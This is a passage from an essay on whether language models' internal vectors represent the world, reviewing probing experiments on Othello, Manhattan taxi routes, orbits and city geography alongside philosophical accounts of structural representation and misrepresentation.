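Some of the similarity between models also comes from their shared design. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that untrained language models, with random weights, were more alike than trained ones. Similarity between two language models is therefore poor evidence that they share a picture of reality. Shared design doesn't explain why captions and pictures agree, though, because shuffling the captions removes the agreement. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, conclude from the evidence as a whole only that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

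Human choice probably can't explain all the agreement. Huh and colleagues arranged colours by how often they occur near each other in small photographs, and got roughly the same layout as those from text and human perception. Photographers choose their subjects, but they have less control over which colours lie next to each other on a leaf or in the sky. Even so, camera makers design cameras to suit human eyes, so colour is not a fully independent check.

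## Artificial worlds in which every stage can be checked

Nobody can write down the mapping from the real world to natural text, which is the first stage in the chain. Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing a world. They choose its items and relations, generate true descriptions of it and train a model on those descriptions alone, so they can inspect every stage.

### A board that the model never receives

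*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) uses the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap some of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. The world is the board, with every square empty, black or white. A description is the list of squares where the players put their discs. It leaves out the colours, the captures and the fact that the squares form a grid. But anyone who knows the rules can replay the list and get the exact board, so the description loses no information about it.

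Li and colleagues trained a small network, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorizing games can't explain this, because a version trained without the games that began with one particular opening move, out of the four possible, still predicted an illegal move only 0.02% of the time.

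Linear probes misread at least 20% of the squares, not much better than on an untrained network, so the network did not seem to encode the board linearly. A small neural network used as a probe misread only 1.7% at the best layer. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that the linear probes had failed because they were trained to classify discs as black or white, while the network encodes whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. Linear probes trained with those labels do recover the board. A probe can therefore miss a structure because the researcher has described it in the wrong terms.

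Li and colleagues also altered the recovered board by changing the network's vectors until the probe read one square differently, say black instead of white. They then let the network finish its prediction and compared its top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, against 2.68 for the unaltered predictions. This worked even for boards that no legal game can produce, so the network's moves depend on the board that the probe reads.

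Later work extended the result to more models. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) says that researchers found linear representations of the board even in single-layer networks. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, and report that all seven learned the board's layout.

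### Legal moves without a map

A high rate of legal moves is weaker evidence that a model has learned the rules than it seems. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proved that, in a world with finitely many states, a model that always allows exactly the legal next moves has recovered all the rules. But a model that is only nearly right may have learned very little. Suppose two players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until every column is full. A program that ignores the game and picks columns at random will make a legal move more than 99% of the time, because columns are rarely full.

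Vafa and colleagues therefore added two tests. The compression test checks whether a model accepts the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state. The distinction test checks whether it accepts different continuations after sequences that lead to different states. Roughly, the first detects a model that splits one state into several, and the second detects a model that merges several states into one.

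They applied both tests to models of Manhattan, represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each description gave a taxi's starting point, its destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "southwest". Every route was possible on the real map. One model learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after random changes to the lengths of the streets, and a third from random walks. For the detour tests, the researchers sometimes replaced the model's chosen turn with a random legal one:

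| Trained on | Legal next turns | Compression | Distinction | Valid routes | With 1% detours | With 10% detours | With 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | about 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Varied shortest routes | about 100% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | about 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The first model found the shortest route for 97% of new trips, but it almost always failed when it had to take a detour at one turn in ten.

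Vafa and colleagues then drew the street map implied by the third model's routes. Some of its streets ran in impossible directions or passed over others. When the researchers added random errors to true routes at the model's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the model was very far from recovering the street map.

### Finding the map inside

For the model trained on random walks, that conclusion now looks wrong. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined its internal vectors. For 99.6% of intersections, the vectors at one layer revealed the taxi's location at least 90% of the time. On intersections left out of its training, a probe given an intersection and a turn found the right next intersection in 89% of cases. When the researchers edited the vectors to represent the taxi at another intersection near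 its goal, the model chose the right turn for the new location in 93% of 200 tests, compared with 8% when they used the vectors of random intersections.

The model sometimes misrepresented the taxi's position. It represents thousands of intersections in fairly few dimensions, so their vectors overlap. When a taxi has already driven a long way and is still far from its destination, which is rare in the training routes, the signal for its true position weakens. Another intersection's vector can then outweigh it, and the model may predict a turn that exists there but not where the taxi is. These errors are systematic, which may be why random errors at the same rate gave a cleaner map.

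The compression test had detected the same problem. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same intersection, and the vectors gave the correct intersection for every pair, including the 94 that had failed the test. The long continuations caused the failures. Strengthening the correct position after every turn raised the share of trips without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%, but raised success on a hard version of the detour test only from 63% to 72%, so either the repair is incomplete or something else is wrong too.

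The models trained on shortest routes do much worse under the same inspection, with only 13% and 17% of intersections meeting the 90% standard. The original probes got the intersection right in over 90% of examples even for these models, but that figure is an average over examples, not a count of intersections. Although every route they learned from was true, these models are the clearest case of good prediction without a good map.

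A model that represents the board accurately may still make illegal moves. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 chess models, the best of which chose legal moves up to 99.98% of the time. They then wrote an opponent that plays legal moves chosen to provoke an illegal reply, and it succeeded at least some of the time against every model. Against a model trained on 16 million human games, it provoked an illegal move in just under 40% of games, or 86% if the game began with 60 random moves. Under another attack, at least four-fifths of the illegal moves by models with the most training data were also illegal on the board that a probe read from their vectors. The vectors mostly encoded the correct board, but it didn't determine the move as it had in Othello.

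### Two true accounts of an orbit

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a model on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted new positions with an R² above 0.9999. Then they trained it further to predict the force on each planet, which under Newton's law is proportional to the product of the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance. The model did badly. When the researchers looked for a formula that fitted its answers, they got a different nonsensical law for each of five samples of solar systems.

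Part of this test may have been impossible. A planet's mass hardly affects its orbit if the planet is much lighter than its sun, so the positions contain almost no information about the planet's mass, which the force depends on. That can't be the whole explanation, because the positions give the distance to the sun, and three of the five formulas leave distance out.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced some of the failure to how the descriptions were written. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate word, so neighbouring positions started out with unrelated vectors. Even after training, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from these vectors with an R² of only 0.86, which is not accurate enough to calculate a force.

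Liu and colleagues gave their own models the coordinates as plain numbers, for simpler orbits around a fixed sun. What the models learned depended on how many past positions they could use:

| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

A model given two positions on an orbit computes something like Newton's forces, while one given a hundred fits an ellipse, as Kepler did, and predicts more accurately. Liu and colleagues regard only the first as real physical understanding, but the ellipse is just as true of these orbits. In their simulations, two exact positions are in practice enough to work out both the force and the ellipse. The models therefore differ mainly in which true structure is easy to read from them, and the one a physicist would choose doesn't predict more accurately.

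### Changing the descriptions and keeping the world

In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) kept the world fixed and varied which facts about it the models were trained on. The world consisted of 5,075 real cities, identified only by code numbers. Models learned from true answers to seven kinds of question, such as how far apart two cities are or what angle three cities form. Models trained only on distances arranged the cities in thread-like shapes, those trained on angles arranged them in a sheet, and those trained on compass directions produced scattered fragments. A linear probe could still recover the cities' coordinates from most of the models.

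Training on two or three kinds of question made the models' geometries much more alike, even when the models had no kind of question in common. A model trained on all seven kinds had a world map in its main directions that was recognizable without a probe.

Park then added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic and trained this model further on questions about them. The model could use the new cities in other kinds of question after learning only their angles, but not after learning only their distances. Distances to known cities are enough to determine a new city's location, so the failure must come from training and not from missing information.

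Xia, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*, varied coverage instead. They scattered 1,024 places over a simulated city 100 km wide and trained a small Qwen model on sentences giving the distance and direction between pairs of places:

| Pairs described | Error in distance for other pairs | Average error of a probe for position |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.11% | 1.2 km |
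| 60% | 0.85% | 1.3 km |
| 40% | 2.63% | 2.1 km |

The losses are small, but the task is easy. With exact distances and directions, 1,023 well-chosen sentences would be enough to determine the whole map, whereas 40% of the pairs gives about 210,000. Real text about small towns is far sparser.

The best evidence on noise comes from arithmetic and algebra. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models on problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that copied these frequencies would assign the correct solution a probability of 50%. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million weights assigned it 59%, though smaller models showed no preference for it. When the errors followed a consistent false rule for each type of problem, the figure was 49%. This fits the earlier calculation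 about crowds, in which independent mistakes cancel and shared ones remain.

Krestnikov also replaced names consistently in Wikipedia paragraphs, changing every "France" to "Japan" and every "Paris" to "Tokyo". Models trained on an equal mix of true and altered paragraphs did not favour the true ones. This is expected, since consistent replacement leaves the relations among the names almost intact.

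A model can, however, learn to recognize some false text. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes a toy world in which true statements tend to appear next to other true statements, and false ones next to false ones. A model can then predict the second statement better by working out whether the first was true. Training therefore favors separating reliable sources from unreliable ones, as long as the unreliable sources are unreliable throughout.

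### From toy worlds to ordinary language

Models trained on ordinary language show signs of the same gap. Vafa and colleagues gave GPT-4 puzzles about who sits where. It solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the seating, but scored only 0.21 on compression. When two sets of clues left the same seatings open, it often gave different answers about which further clues were possible. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) reports partial recovery of the world model in language models given further training on planning problems, and warns that the models' internal states may not agree with measures based on their outputs.

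Natural text could be easier or harder for a model to learn from than these toy descriptions. People write for a purpose, which makes their text more like shortest routes than random walks, and models trained on purposeful routes through Manhattan didn't learn most of the map. Li and colleagues also recovered a less accurate board from a model trained on championship games than from one trained on random games, though there were less than 1% as many championship games. On the other hand, people describe the same places in many ways, by distance, direction, climate and history, and in Park's experiment this kind of variety made the models' geometries more similar. The toy experiments don't show which effect is stronger in natural text.

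Researchers could correct the early conclusions about Othello and Manhattan because they had the true board and the true map to check against. Most subjects people write about have no such reference. When a probe fails on one of those subjects, the structure may be missing, or it may be present in terms nobody has thought to look for, as happened with Othello until researchers probed for "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white".

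## Whether an inaccurate or partial match can still represent

Language models match the world imperfectly in every domain that researchers have measured. When a probe of a model's vectors puts a town hundreds of kilometres from its true position, the model may represent the town badly or not at all. Which of these is right depends on what makes something represent one thing rather than another, and on whether the quality of the match is part of that.

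### The argument from error

If a map represented whatever it matched exactly and nothing else, no map could be wrong. The earlier sketch map puts Reno too close to San Diego, so it wouldn't be even a bad map of the American West. If four towns in Kazakhstan happened to lie in exactly the arrangement on the sketch, it would be a perfect map of those towns.

The theory improves slightly if a map represents whatever it matches *best*. Some error is then possible, because even the best match may be imperfect. But a map could never fit something else better than it fits its own subject. If a slip of the pen made the sketch fit the Kazakh towns better than the American cities, then under this theory it would represent the Kazakh towns, when it should just be a less accurate map of the American cities.

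Cummins (1996), in *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes*, starts from this problem. Causal theories have it too. If a horse triggers the mental symbol that cows usually trigger, horses are among the symbol's causes, so a simple causal theory implies that the symbol means "cow or horse" and that nobody has made a mistake.

Cummins describes a chess program that works out where the pieces will stand after a certain series of moves. It builds a grid to represent that position, but the grid describes a different position, a stalemate, so the program rejects the move it was considering. The grid's *content* is the stalemate, and its *target*, the thing the program is using it to represent, is the position after the moves. An error is a mismatch between content and target, so whatever determines the target must be independent of whatever determines the content.

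Cummins holds that function fixes the target. A chess program may have a variable called CURRENT_POSITION, and the rest of the program treats whatever that variable holds as the current position. If a bug puts the wrong board there, the program has a false representation of the current position, not a true representation of some other game. Bartels also separates content from target, holding that a homomorphism fixes only the content.

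Philosophers disagree about how much this leaves for the match to explain. In *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement*, Shea reads Ruth Millikan as treating isomorphism as the basic representing relation and bringing in function mainly to allow for error. He asks whether the isomorphism then explains anything substantial.

If Cummins is right, losses along the chain from world to text to model make a representation less accurate but don't change what it represents. A poor copy of the sketch map is a less accurate map of the same four cities. This holds only if whatever fixes the target also survives the chain, and sometimes it may not. For example, the static word vector for "Portland" blends two cities. We can't say how inaccurate the vector's distances are until something settles which city's distances they should match.

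### Loosening the match

Isomorphism is too strict a requirement for almost any real representation. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, list structural isomorphism among five conditions for mental representation and argue that language models meet it, citing studies of colour and direction. The colour vectors of text-only models agree only weakly with perceptual colour space, so the condition must allow a much looser match than isomorphism.

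One way to loosen it is to ask what the match is for. Swoyer valued representations for the reasoning they allow, and that reasoning depends on the direction in which a mapping preserves relations. A homomorphism from world to map guarantees that whenever a relation R holds in the world, the corresponding relation S holds on the map. Someone reading the map has to reason from S to R, and the guarantee lets them conclude only that R does not hold where S does not. In the earlier mapping from cities to time zones, let R be "no further east than". Toronto's zone is further east than Reno's, so S fails for Toronto and Reno, and a reader can conclude that Toronto is further east than Reno. Portland and Reno share a zone, so S holds in both directions and the reader learns nothing about which is further east. Swoyer's definition handles this by letting a mapping preserve some relations from world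 to representation and others from representation to world.

What merging means also depends on the direction of the mapping. In *Formats of representation in large language models*, Mallory now prefers to define structural representation by homomorphism rather than partial isomorphism, after criticism by Maley in *Structural Representation is Analog Representation*. Mallory's mappings run from representations to things, so merging means that two representations stand for the same thing. A one-to-one mapping would rule this out, and Mallory sees no reason to do so. A model may well have one vector for "NYC" and another for "New York City". But when the mapping runs from things to representations, as in the chain from world to model, merging means that two towns share a vector, and the model can't tell them apart.

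The philosophers Newton da Costa and Steven French loosen the relations instead. In their *partial structures*, a relation can hold between two items, fail to hold, or be left open. A guidebook that omits Reno leaves every comparison involving Reno open, and a partial isomorphism has to match only the settled cases. This approach handles gaps well but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016) notes, it handles distortion less well. The sketch map wrongly shows San Diego as nearer to Reno than Portland is, so that comparison is settled and doesn't match. Someone could restore the partial match by declaring the comparison open, but then the account would no longer count the sketch as wrong, even though it still shows San Diego as nearer.

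Requiring an exact homomorphism between the map and its target leads to the same difficulty with distortion. (Pero and Suárez compare the various mappings in detail.) Bartels avoids the difficulty by distinguishing a representation's content from its target. The sketch's content is a possible arrangement of four cities, which the sketch matches exactly. The error is the difference between that arrangement and the real one. On this view, distortion makes a representation less accurate but doesn't determine whether it represents its target.

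In *Meaning from matching*, Mamak and Miłkowski (2025) allow the match itself to be partial. They compare two systems for sorting items into types, where an item can belong to a type to some degree. Their relation, *infocorrespondence*, requires the two systems to agree for at least some items and some types. They argue that this is enough to support reasoning from one system to the other, as when a program that reads typewritten pages guesses a blotted letter from the letters around it. This requirement is very weak, since agreement on one item and one type would satisfy it. They therefore add that a representing system must be able to evaluate its information, for example by checking whether several sources are consistent.

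### Success that depends on the match

Artiga (2026) lists ten versions of the view that a mechanism is a clear case of representation partly because it exploits a structural match. Lee and Calder, whom Williams quotes, summarize the usual conditions: a system carries out a task, the outcome depends on a component that structurally resembles things relevant to the task, and success depends on the *degree* of resemblance.

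Their example is a rat finding its way with a cognitive map. Each place cell in the rat's hippocampus is most active in a particular place. Cells for adjacent places tend to excite each other, so the pattern of connections matches the layout of the places. In several models of route planning, the rat's brain runs through these connections in advance to find a short path to a goal. If some connections don't fit the layout, the rat should take more wrong turns.

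The last condition allows the match to be poor, provided that a better one would bring more success and a worse one less. It also suggests an experiment: damage or repair the match and see whether performance worsens or improves. Beckmann and colleagues did something close to this with the taxi model trained on random walks. When they strengthened its signal for the taxi's true position, the model made illegal turns on fewer trips.

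For vectors, using a match requires an operation that acts on the relations between them. Mallory points out that attention does this by computing inner products between vectors, whereas some older networks compress everything into a single vector and have no step that compares vectors. Mallory also notes that when vectors are orderly, small errors in a vector cause only small errors in what it represents. The scrambled codes from earlier lack this advantage. If a reader mistakes Reno's code, 1, for a 2, the result is Portland, two places away in the ranking from south to north. With the true ranks, a mistake of one always gives a neighbouring city in the ranking.

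### The London Underground map

Contessa's *Representation, Interpretation, and Surrogative Reasoning* uses the London Underground to distinguish several senses of "represent". The Underground's logo *denotes* the network, which means it stands for the network by convention, but nobody can use it to plan a journey. The map also denotes the network, and people can use it to draw conclusions about the network, which Contessa calls *epistemic representation*. If those conclusions are true, the representation is also *faithful*.

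The map keeps the connections between stations and their order along each line but not the distances between them. Covent Garden and Leicester Square are less than 300 metres apart, while some neighbouring stations at the edge of the network are several kilometres apart, and the map does not draw these gaps to scale. A user who knows the conventions takes a coloured line between two stations to stand for a direct train, and takes length to stand for nothing. Contessa describes an inference that follows the conventions as *valid*, even if its conclusion is false, and as *sound* if the conclusion is also true:

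| Inference | Valid? | True today? |
|---|---|---|
| A direct train runs from Holborn to Bethnal Green | Yes | Yes |
| That train reaches Bank before Bethnal Green | Yes | Yes |
| No direct train runs from Holborn to Highbury & Islington | Yes | Yes |
| No direct train runs from Euston to Oxford Circus (from a 1930s map) | Yes | No |
| Neighbouring stations drawn equally far apart are equally far apart | No | No |

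The two conclusions are false for different reasons. The 1930s map predates the Victoria line, so it misrepresents today's network. It is still a map of the network, and a user who knows about the missing line can get around with it. The conclusion about distances is the reader's mistake, because the map isn't meant to show distances between stations. Measuring its distortion in kilometres would give a large error, even though millions of people use the map without trouble.

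A language model's vectors come without a key explaining what they represent. If the distances between them poorly match the distances between cities, the model may represent distance badly, or the distances between vectors may represent something else or nothing. We can settle this for the Underground map by asking how people read it, but for a model we have to find out which relations its later layers use.

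### Objections to any account based on matching

Suárez (2003), in *Scientific Representation*, argues that representation can't consist in similarity or isomorphism, because both have logical properties that representation lacks. A thing is isomorphic to itself, and if a map is isomorphic to a city, the city is isomorphic to the map. But maps don't normally represent themselves, and cities don't represent maps.

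Similarity can also pick out the wrong target. Suppose someone today happens to look like Pope Innocent X in Velázquez's portrait. A visitor who takes the painting to be a portrait of that person is mistaken, but a pure similarity theory implies that the visitor is right. In Hilary Putnam's example, an ant leaves a trail in the sand that happens to look like Winston Churchill, but the ant has never seen Churchill and hasn't drawn anyone.

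A further worry is that matches are too easy to find. Nelson Goodman observed that any two things are similar in some respect. Isomorphisms are easy to find too. Four apples in order of weight are isomorphic to four cities in order of longitude, as any two orders of four items are. Even the distances between the cities can be matched if one may invent relations between the apples. Logicians define a relation as a list of the items it holds between, so one can declare that the red apple stands at 710 from the green one, and so on for every distance in the table of cities. Allowing approximate matches makes them even easier to find. Requiring that a system use the match, as *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* does, helps because it rules out most invented relations.

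How serious the worry is depends on what one is free to choose. In tests of language models, the pairing isn't free, because the vector matched with Reno must be the one the model produces for the name "Reno". If ten city names fell in random order along a direction fixed in advance, the chance of their matching the cities' west-to-east order exactly would be one in 3.6 million, or about one in 360,000 if one pair of neighbours may be swapped. But researchers fit a probe's direction to the data. In a space with thousands of dimensions, some direction will almost always put any ten vectors in any chosen order, so a perfect score on the ten used for fitting is not evidence of a real match. A good score on places left out of the fitting can show that a match isn't an accident.

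Most of these objections concern what determines a model's target, and they leave matching a smaller role. Poznic (2015), in *Representation and Similarity*, reviews Suárez's arguments and concludes that similarity isn't sufficient for representation but may still be necessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a similar retreat. Once defenders of similarity or isomorphism add a person who uses the model to represent something, that person's intention connects the model to its target, and the match becomes a standard of accuracy.

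Suárez's own proposal, in *An Inferential Conception of Scientific Representation*, has two requirements. The way a representation is used must direct people to its target, and the representation must let competent, informed people draw specific conclusions about that target. Suárez gives the example of two pens on a sheet of paper that stand for two ships on the sea. People can work out from the pens that the ships might collide, but they couldn't if the paper stood for the ships and the pens for the sea. So even when a person decides what stands for what, structure affects how much anyone can learn. *Informational versus functional theories of scientific representation* (Chakravartty 2009) discusses the apparent conflict between theories based on match and theories based on use. Poznic follows Chakravartty in treating them as complementary. This seems right for maps, because use explains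 which city a map represents and match explains why the map is helpful there.

### Whether representation passes down a chain

Exact homomorphisms compose, but representation may not pass down a chain as reliably. A photocopy of a hiking map does seem to be a map of the hills. But according to Suárez, Francis Bacon's variation on Velázquez's portrait of the Pope represents the portrait and not the Pope. Suárez also gives the example of an engineer's graph of the Forth Rail Bridge, which does not represent Edinburgh even though the bridge is an emblem of the city.

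The bridge is a weak counterexample here because it stands for Edinburgh as an emblem and shares no useful structure with the city. Bacon's picture is more relevant because a likeness survives both steps, though some viewers would say it also shows the Pope.

The photocopy represents the hills when a hiker uses it, and the original map when a library catalogues it among old maps. We can tell the two uses apart by what would count as a mistake. The copyist's slip that partly corrected the sketch map is an error in the catalogue, where the copy is supposed to match the original, but an improvement for a driver.

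Representation is therefore not transitive in general, but it can pass down a chain when someone or something uses the last item in place of the first. The bounds on accumulated error don't establish that this has happened. They limit how inaccurate a model's vectors can be as a map of the world, if they are a map of the world. (Whether they are more like the hiker's photocopy or the library's is the subject of the next section.)

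### How much match is enough

Poznic argues that a vehicle represents a target only if the two are similar in relevant respects and to a specific degree. This threshold would exclude the accidental resemblances that make matching look trivial. But it would also mean that the least accurate vehicles don't represent their targets at all. Contessa imagines a scientist who proposes a serious model of some system and then discovers that every conclusion drawn from it is false. It seems more natural to say that the model was completely wrong about the system than that it never represented it.

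It is also hard to say what the threshold should measure. CIELAB's distances, for example, correlated well with people's colour ratings but identified very few of the colours, so CIELAB could pass a test of correlation and fail a test of identification. Each link in a chain can also meet a threshold that the whole chain misses. With a threshold of 0.7, two links at 0.8 would each pass, but the end-to-end correlation, typically 0.64, would fail.

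Something like a threshold for how well a representation matches its target may still be needed where no person decides what stands for what. Contessa allows someone to use the Rutherford model of the atom to represent a hockey puck on a frozen pond, even though the result is absurd. Nobody makes such a decision for each of a language model's vectors. If the model's vectors for places didn't match geography at all, the model could not use any match, and there would be no reason to say that the vectors represented geography structurally. But the threshold applies to the vectors as a system. Once the system matches well enough to be useful, a single vector can be wrong by any amount and still represent its place. If the model puts a village on the wrong continent, that can count as misrepresenting the village, because the same scheme works for thousands of other places.

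Others treat the question as a matter of degree. Niiniluoto (2020) suggests that *truthlikeness*, the idea that one false theory can be closer to the truth than another, can clarify misrepresentation. This works well for accuracy, since distortion and correlation both come in degrees, but less well for what a representation is about. The people in San Diego who wrongly pointed northeast to Reno were thinking about Reno just as much as those who pointed northwest. Contessa similarly holds that faithfulness comes in degrees but representation doesn't. The blended vector for "Portland" may be an exception, though it seems divided between two cities rather than weakly about one.

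How good a match has to be also depends on the task. Poznic borrows an example from the philosopher Paul Teller. Nobody is exactly six feet tall, but "six feet" is accurate enough to distinguish someone about that tall from someone around five feet. Newton's mechanics is accurate enough for many calculations about planets, despite small errors that relativity corrects. The Underground map is good enough for changing trains but not for deciding whether to walk. A model whose typical error is several hundred kilometres may be accurate enough for guessing a town's language, but it is useless for finding the nearest hospital.

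This seems the best account of when a match is *adequate*, but adequacy alone can't make something a representation, because some tasks are so easy that a system can succeed without any match. The program that drops discs at random into very tall columns nearly always makes legal moves, and it has no representation of the board. Lee and Calder's last condition excludes this program because its success doesn't depend on any resemblance.

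The Manhattan model trained on shortest routes is a harder case. It handled ordinary trips well but usually failed when the researchers forced detours. It may have a rough map that is adequate for ordinary trips but not for detours, or it may handle ordinary trips without a map. Its failures on detours fit both explanations, so to decide between them, researchers would have to damage whatever match its vectors have with the streets and see whether it gets worse at ordinary trips.

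## Whether the model's states are about the text or about the world

A language model's vectors for cities may match the map well without being about the cities. They may instead reflect the statistics of text, with the geography as a side effect. A probe can't rule this out, however precisely it measures the match.

### The octopus

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the best-known version of this worry in 2020, in a story that the philosopher Iwan Williams retells. Two English speakers on separate desert islands exchange telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at finding patterns and eventually learns which signals tend to follow which. It then breaks the cable and sends one islander replies much like those the other would have sent. The islander uses "coconut" to talk about coconuts, but the octopus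 has never experienced coconuts and can't connect the signal with them. Bender and Koller conclude that the octopus doesn't understand the messages, and that the same is true of a model trained only on text.

The octopus argument concerns understanding English, but it raises the same problem for internal representations. It is most persuasive if a state can be about a thing only through causal or informational contact with it. One could reply that the octopus has such contact indirectly, since the signals correlate with coconuts. Williams sees a significant hurdle for this reply, because people often talk about things that are absent, past or fictional, so the word "coconut" is poor evidence that a coconut is nearby.

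Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, replies by appealing to structure. Programs can build a bilingual dictionary by lining up the vectors for two languages, without learning from any translations. Søgaard argues that this would be impossible if models learned only syntax and the relations among words. On this reasoning, the octopus could learn from the signals how coconuts relate to palm trees, beaches and thirst. If it also had its own memories of a beach, it could use those relations to identify the coconuts in them.

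This reply establishes less than it may seem to. A bilingual dictionary matches words with words, and the two languages could share a structure because their speakers talk about similar things in similar ways. Søgaard distinguishes *weak* referential semantics, a match with another representation of the world, from *strong* referential semantics, which concerns the world itself, and claims evidence only for the weak kind. Eichholtz (2023), in *A Critique of Cross-modal Vector Space Alignment for Capturing Referential Semantics*, discusses an earlier proposal by Søgaard to match word vectors with the vectors an image model produces for objects. That proposal still matches one set of vectors with another. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, object that connecting one representation only with another doesn't explain how either comes to be about anything.

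A geometry copied from text statistics would also align with an image model if those statistics resembled the world closely enough. A successful alignment is therefore compatible with the rival explanation that the model copied its geometry from text. Evidence that the model *uses* its match with the world would count against that explanation.

### Which relations the model uses

The first of Williams's two conditions for use is that the model's processing must be causally sensitive to the relations among its internal states. In an example Williams borrows from Nicholas Shea, neurons differ slightly in colour, and their hues happen to match some structure in the environment. Nothing in the brain responds to a neuron's hue, so the hues don't represent that structure.

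Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick provide some evidence of sensitivity in language models. They gave a model a question about the capital of France, with the answer, and then asked for the capital of Poland. In certain layers, the model added a particular vector to its state, and without this addition it answered "Poland" instead of "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same vector to the model's state on other prompts, the model named Beijing where it had been about to name China, and Mogadishu where it had been about to name Somalia.

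The intervention often failed. In many cases the capital moved up the model's ranking of possible next words without reaching the top, and in 37% of cases nothing happened. The failure rate was lower for some other tasks, such as putting verbs into the past tense.

Williams suggests, as a speculation, that the model works out the step from "France" to "Paris" and takes the same step from "Poland". If so, its processing is sensitive to the difference between two vectors. That doesn't make it sensitive to distances, which are what most comparisons of geometry measure. Suppose four vectors have just two numbers each:

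| | Original | First number divided by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| France | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Paris | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Poland | (3, 0) | (0.3, 0) |
| Warsaw | (3, 1) | (0.3, 1) |

In both versions, adding (0, 1) to a country gives its capital. But France is three times as far from Poland as from Paris in the original, and less than a third as far from Poland as from Paris after the change. A model could therefore use the differences between vectors without using the distances. Søgaard cites the work of Merullo and colleagues as evidence that models draw inferences from distances, but it better supports the claim that they draw inferences from differences.

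Williams therefore wants researchers to test each relation separately. Some will probably fail, as small steps around the ring of weekdays did in Llama-3.1-8B.

### Poland moves its capital

The second condition is that success at the task must depend on how well the internal structure matches its target. Distances in the activity of a frog's neurons might happen to match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. Even if the frog's brain used those neural distances to catch flies, its success would not depend on their match with the asteroids.

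Applying this condition requires knowing what the task is. Williams imagines that Poland officially moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków. The news spreads slowly, so most people go on writing that the capital is Warsaw, and nobody retrains the model. The model's answer "Warsaw" is now a failure if its task is to name the capital, but still a success if its task is to predict the next word.

The difference can be large. Suppose that after the move, 98 of every 100 new sentences that name Poland's capital still say Warsaw and the other two say Kraków. In pretraining, a model's loss on a word is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that word. A model that gives Warsaw 98% and Kraków 2% has an average loss of 0.14 bits on these sentences. A model that has learned of the move and gives Kraków 98% and Warsaw 2% has an average loss of 5.5 bits. Pretraining would push this better-informed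 model back towards the outdated answer.

Following Shea, Williams determines a model's task from its history. A frog snaps at small, dark, flying things, and the habit survived because those things were usually flies, which are food. Catching a fly therefore counts as success, and catching a pellet does not. For a language model, the relevant history is its training. Pretraining compares the predicted word with the actual one and doesn't penalize a common falsehood. Further training on human preferences can penalize it when raters mark down false answers. On this account, "Warsaw" is a success for a model with only pretraining and a failure for one also trained to answer truthfully.

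However, the task of predicting text doesn't determine whether a model uses a match with the world or only a match with the text. To continue a passage by someone who is bad at geography, a model could look up the true capital internally and then alter it to suit the writer, which would use a match with the world. It could also produce likely words without that match, by relying directly on which city names tend to follow which country names.

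### Tightening one match at a time

Williams proposes an experiment to tell the two methods apart, using cases where the world and the text statistics differ. Australia's capital is Canberra, but "Australia" probably occurs more often with "Sydney". "Nigeria" probably occurs more often with "Lagos" than with the capital, Abuja. Researchers would pick a layer and adjust its vectors so that the relations between them fit the true pairs of countries and capitals more closely. Then they would restore the original vectors and adjust them to fit the most frequent pairs instead. If the model relies on a match with the world, there should be a layer where the first adjustment improves performance more than the second. Likewise, loosening the match the model relies on should reduce performance more than loosening the other.

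The measure of performance depends on the model's training. It is how high a probability the model gives to the words people actually write, even when what they write is false, if the model has only been pretrained, and how often it gives true answers if it was trained to be truthful. The two adjustments should also be about equally large, since a bigger change to the vectors might do more damage whatever its direction.

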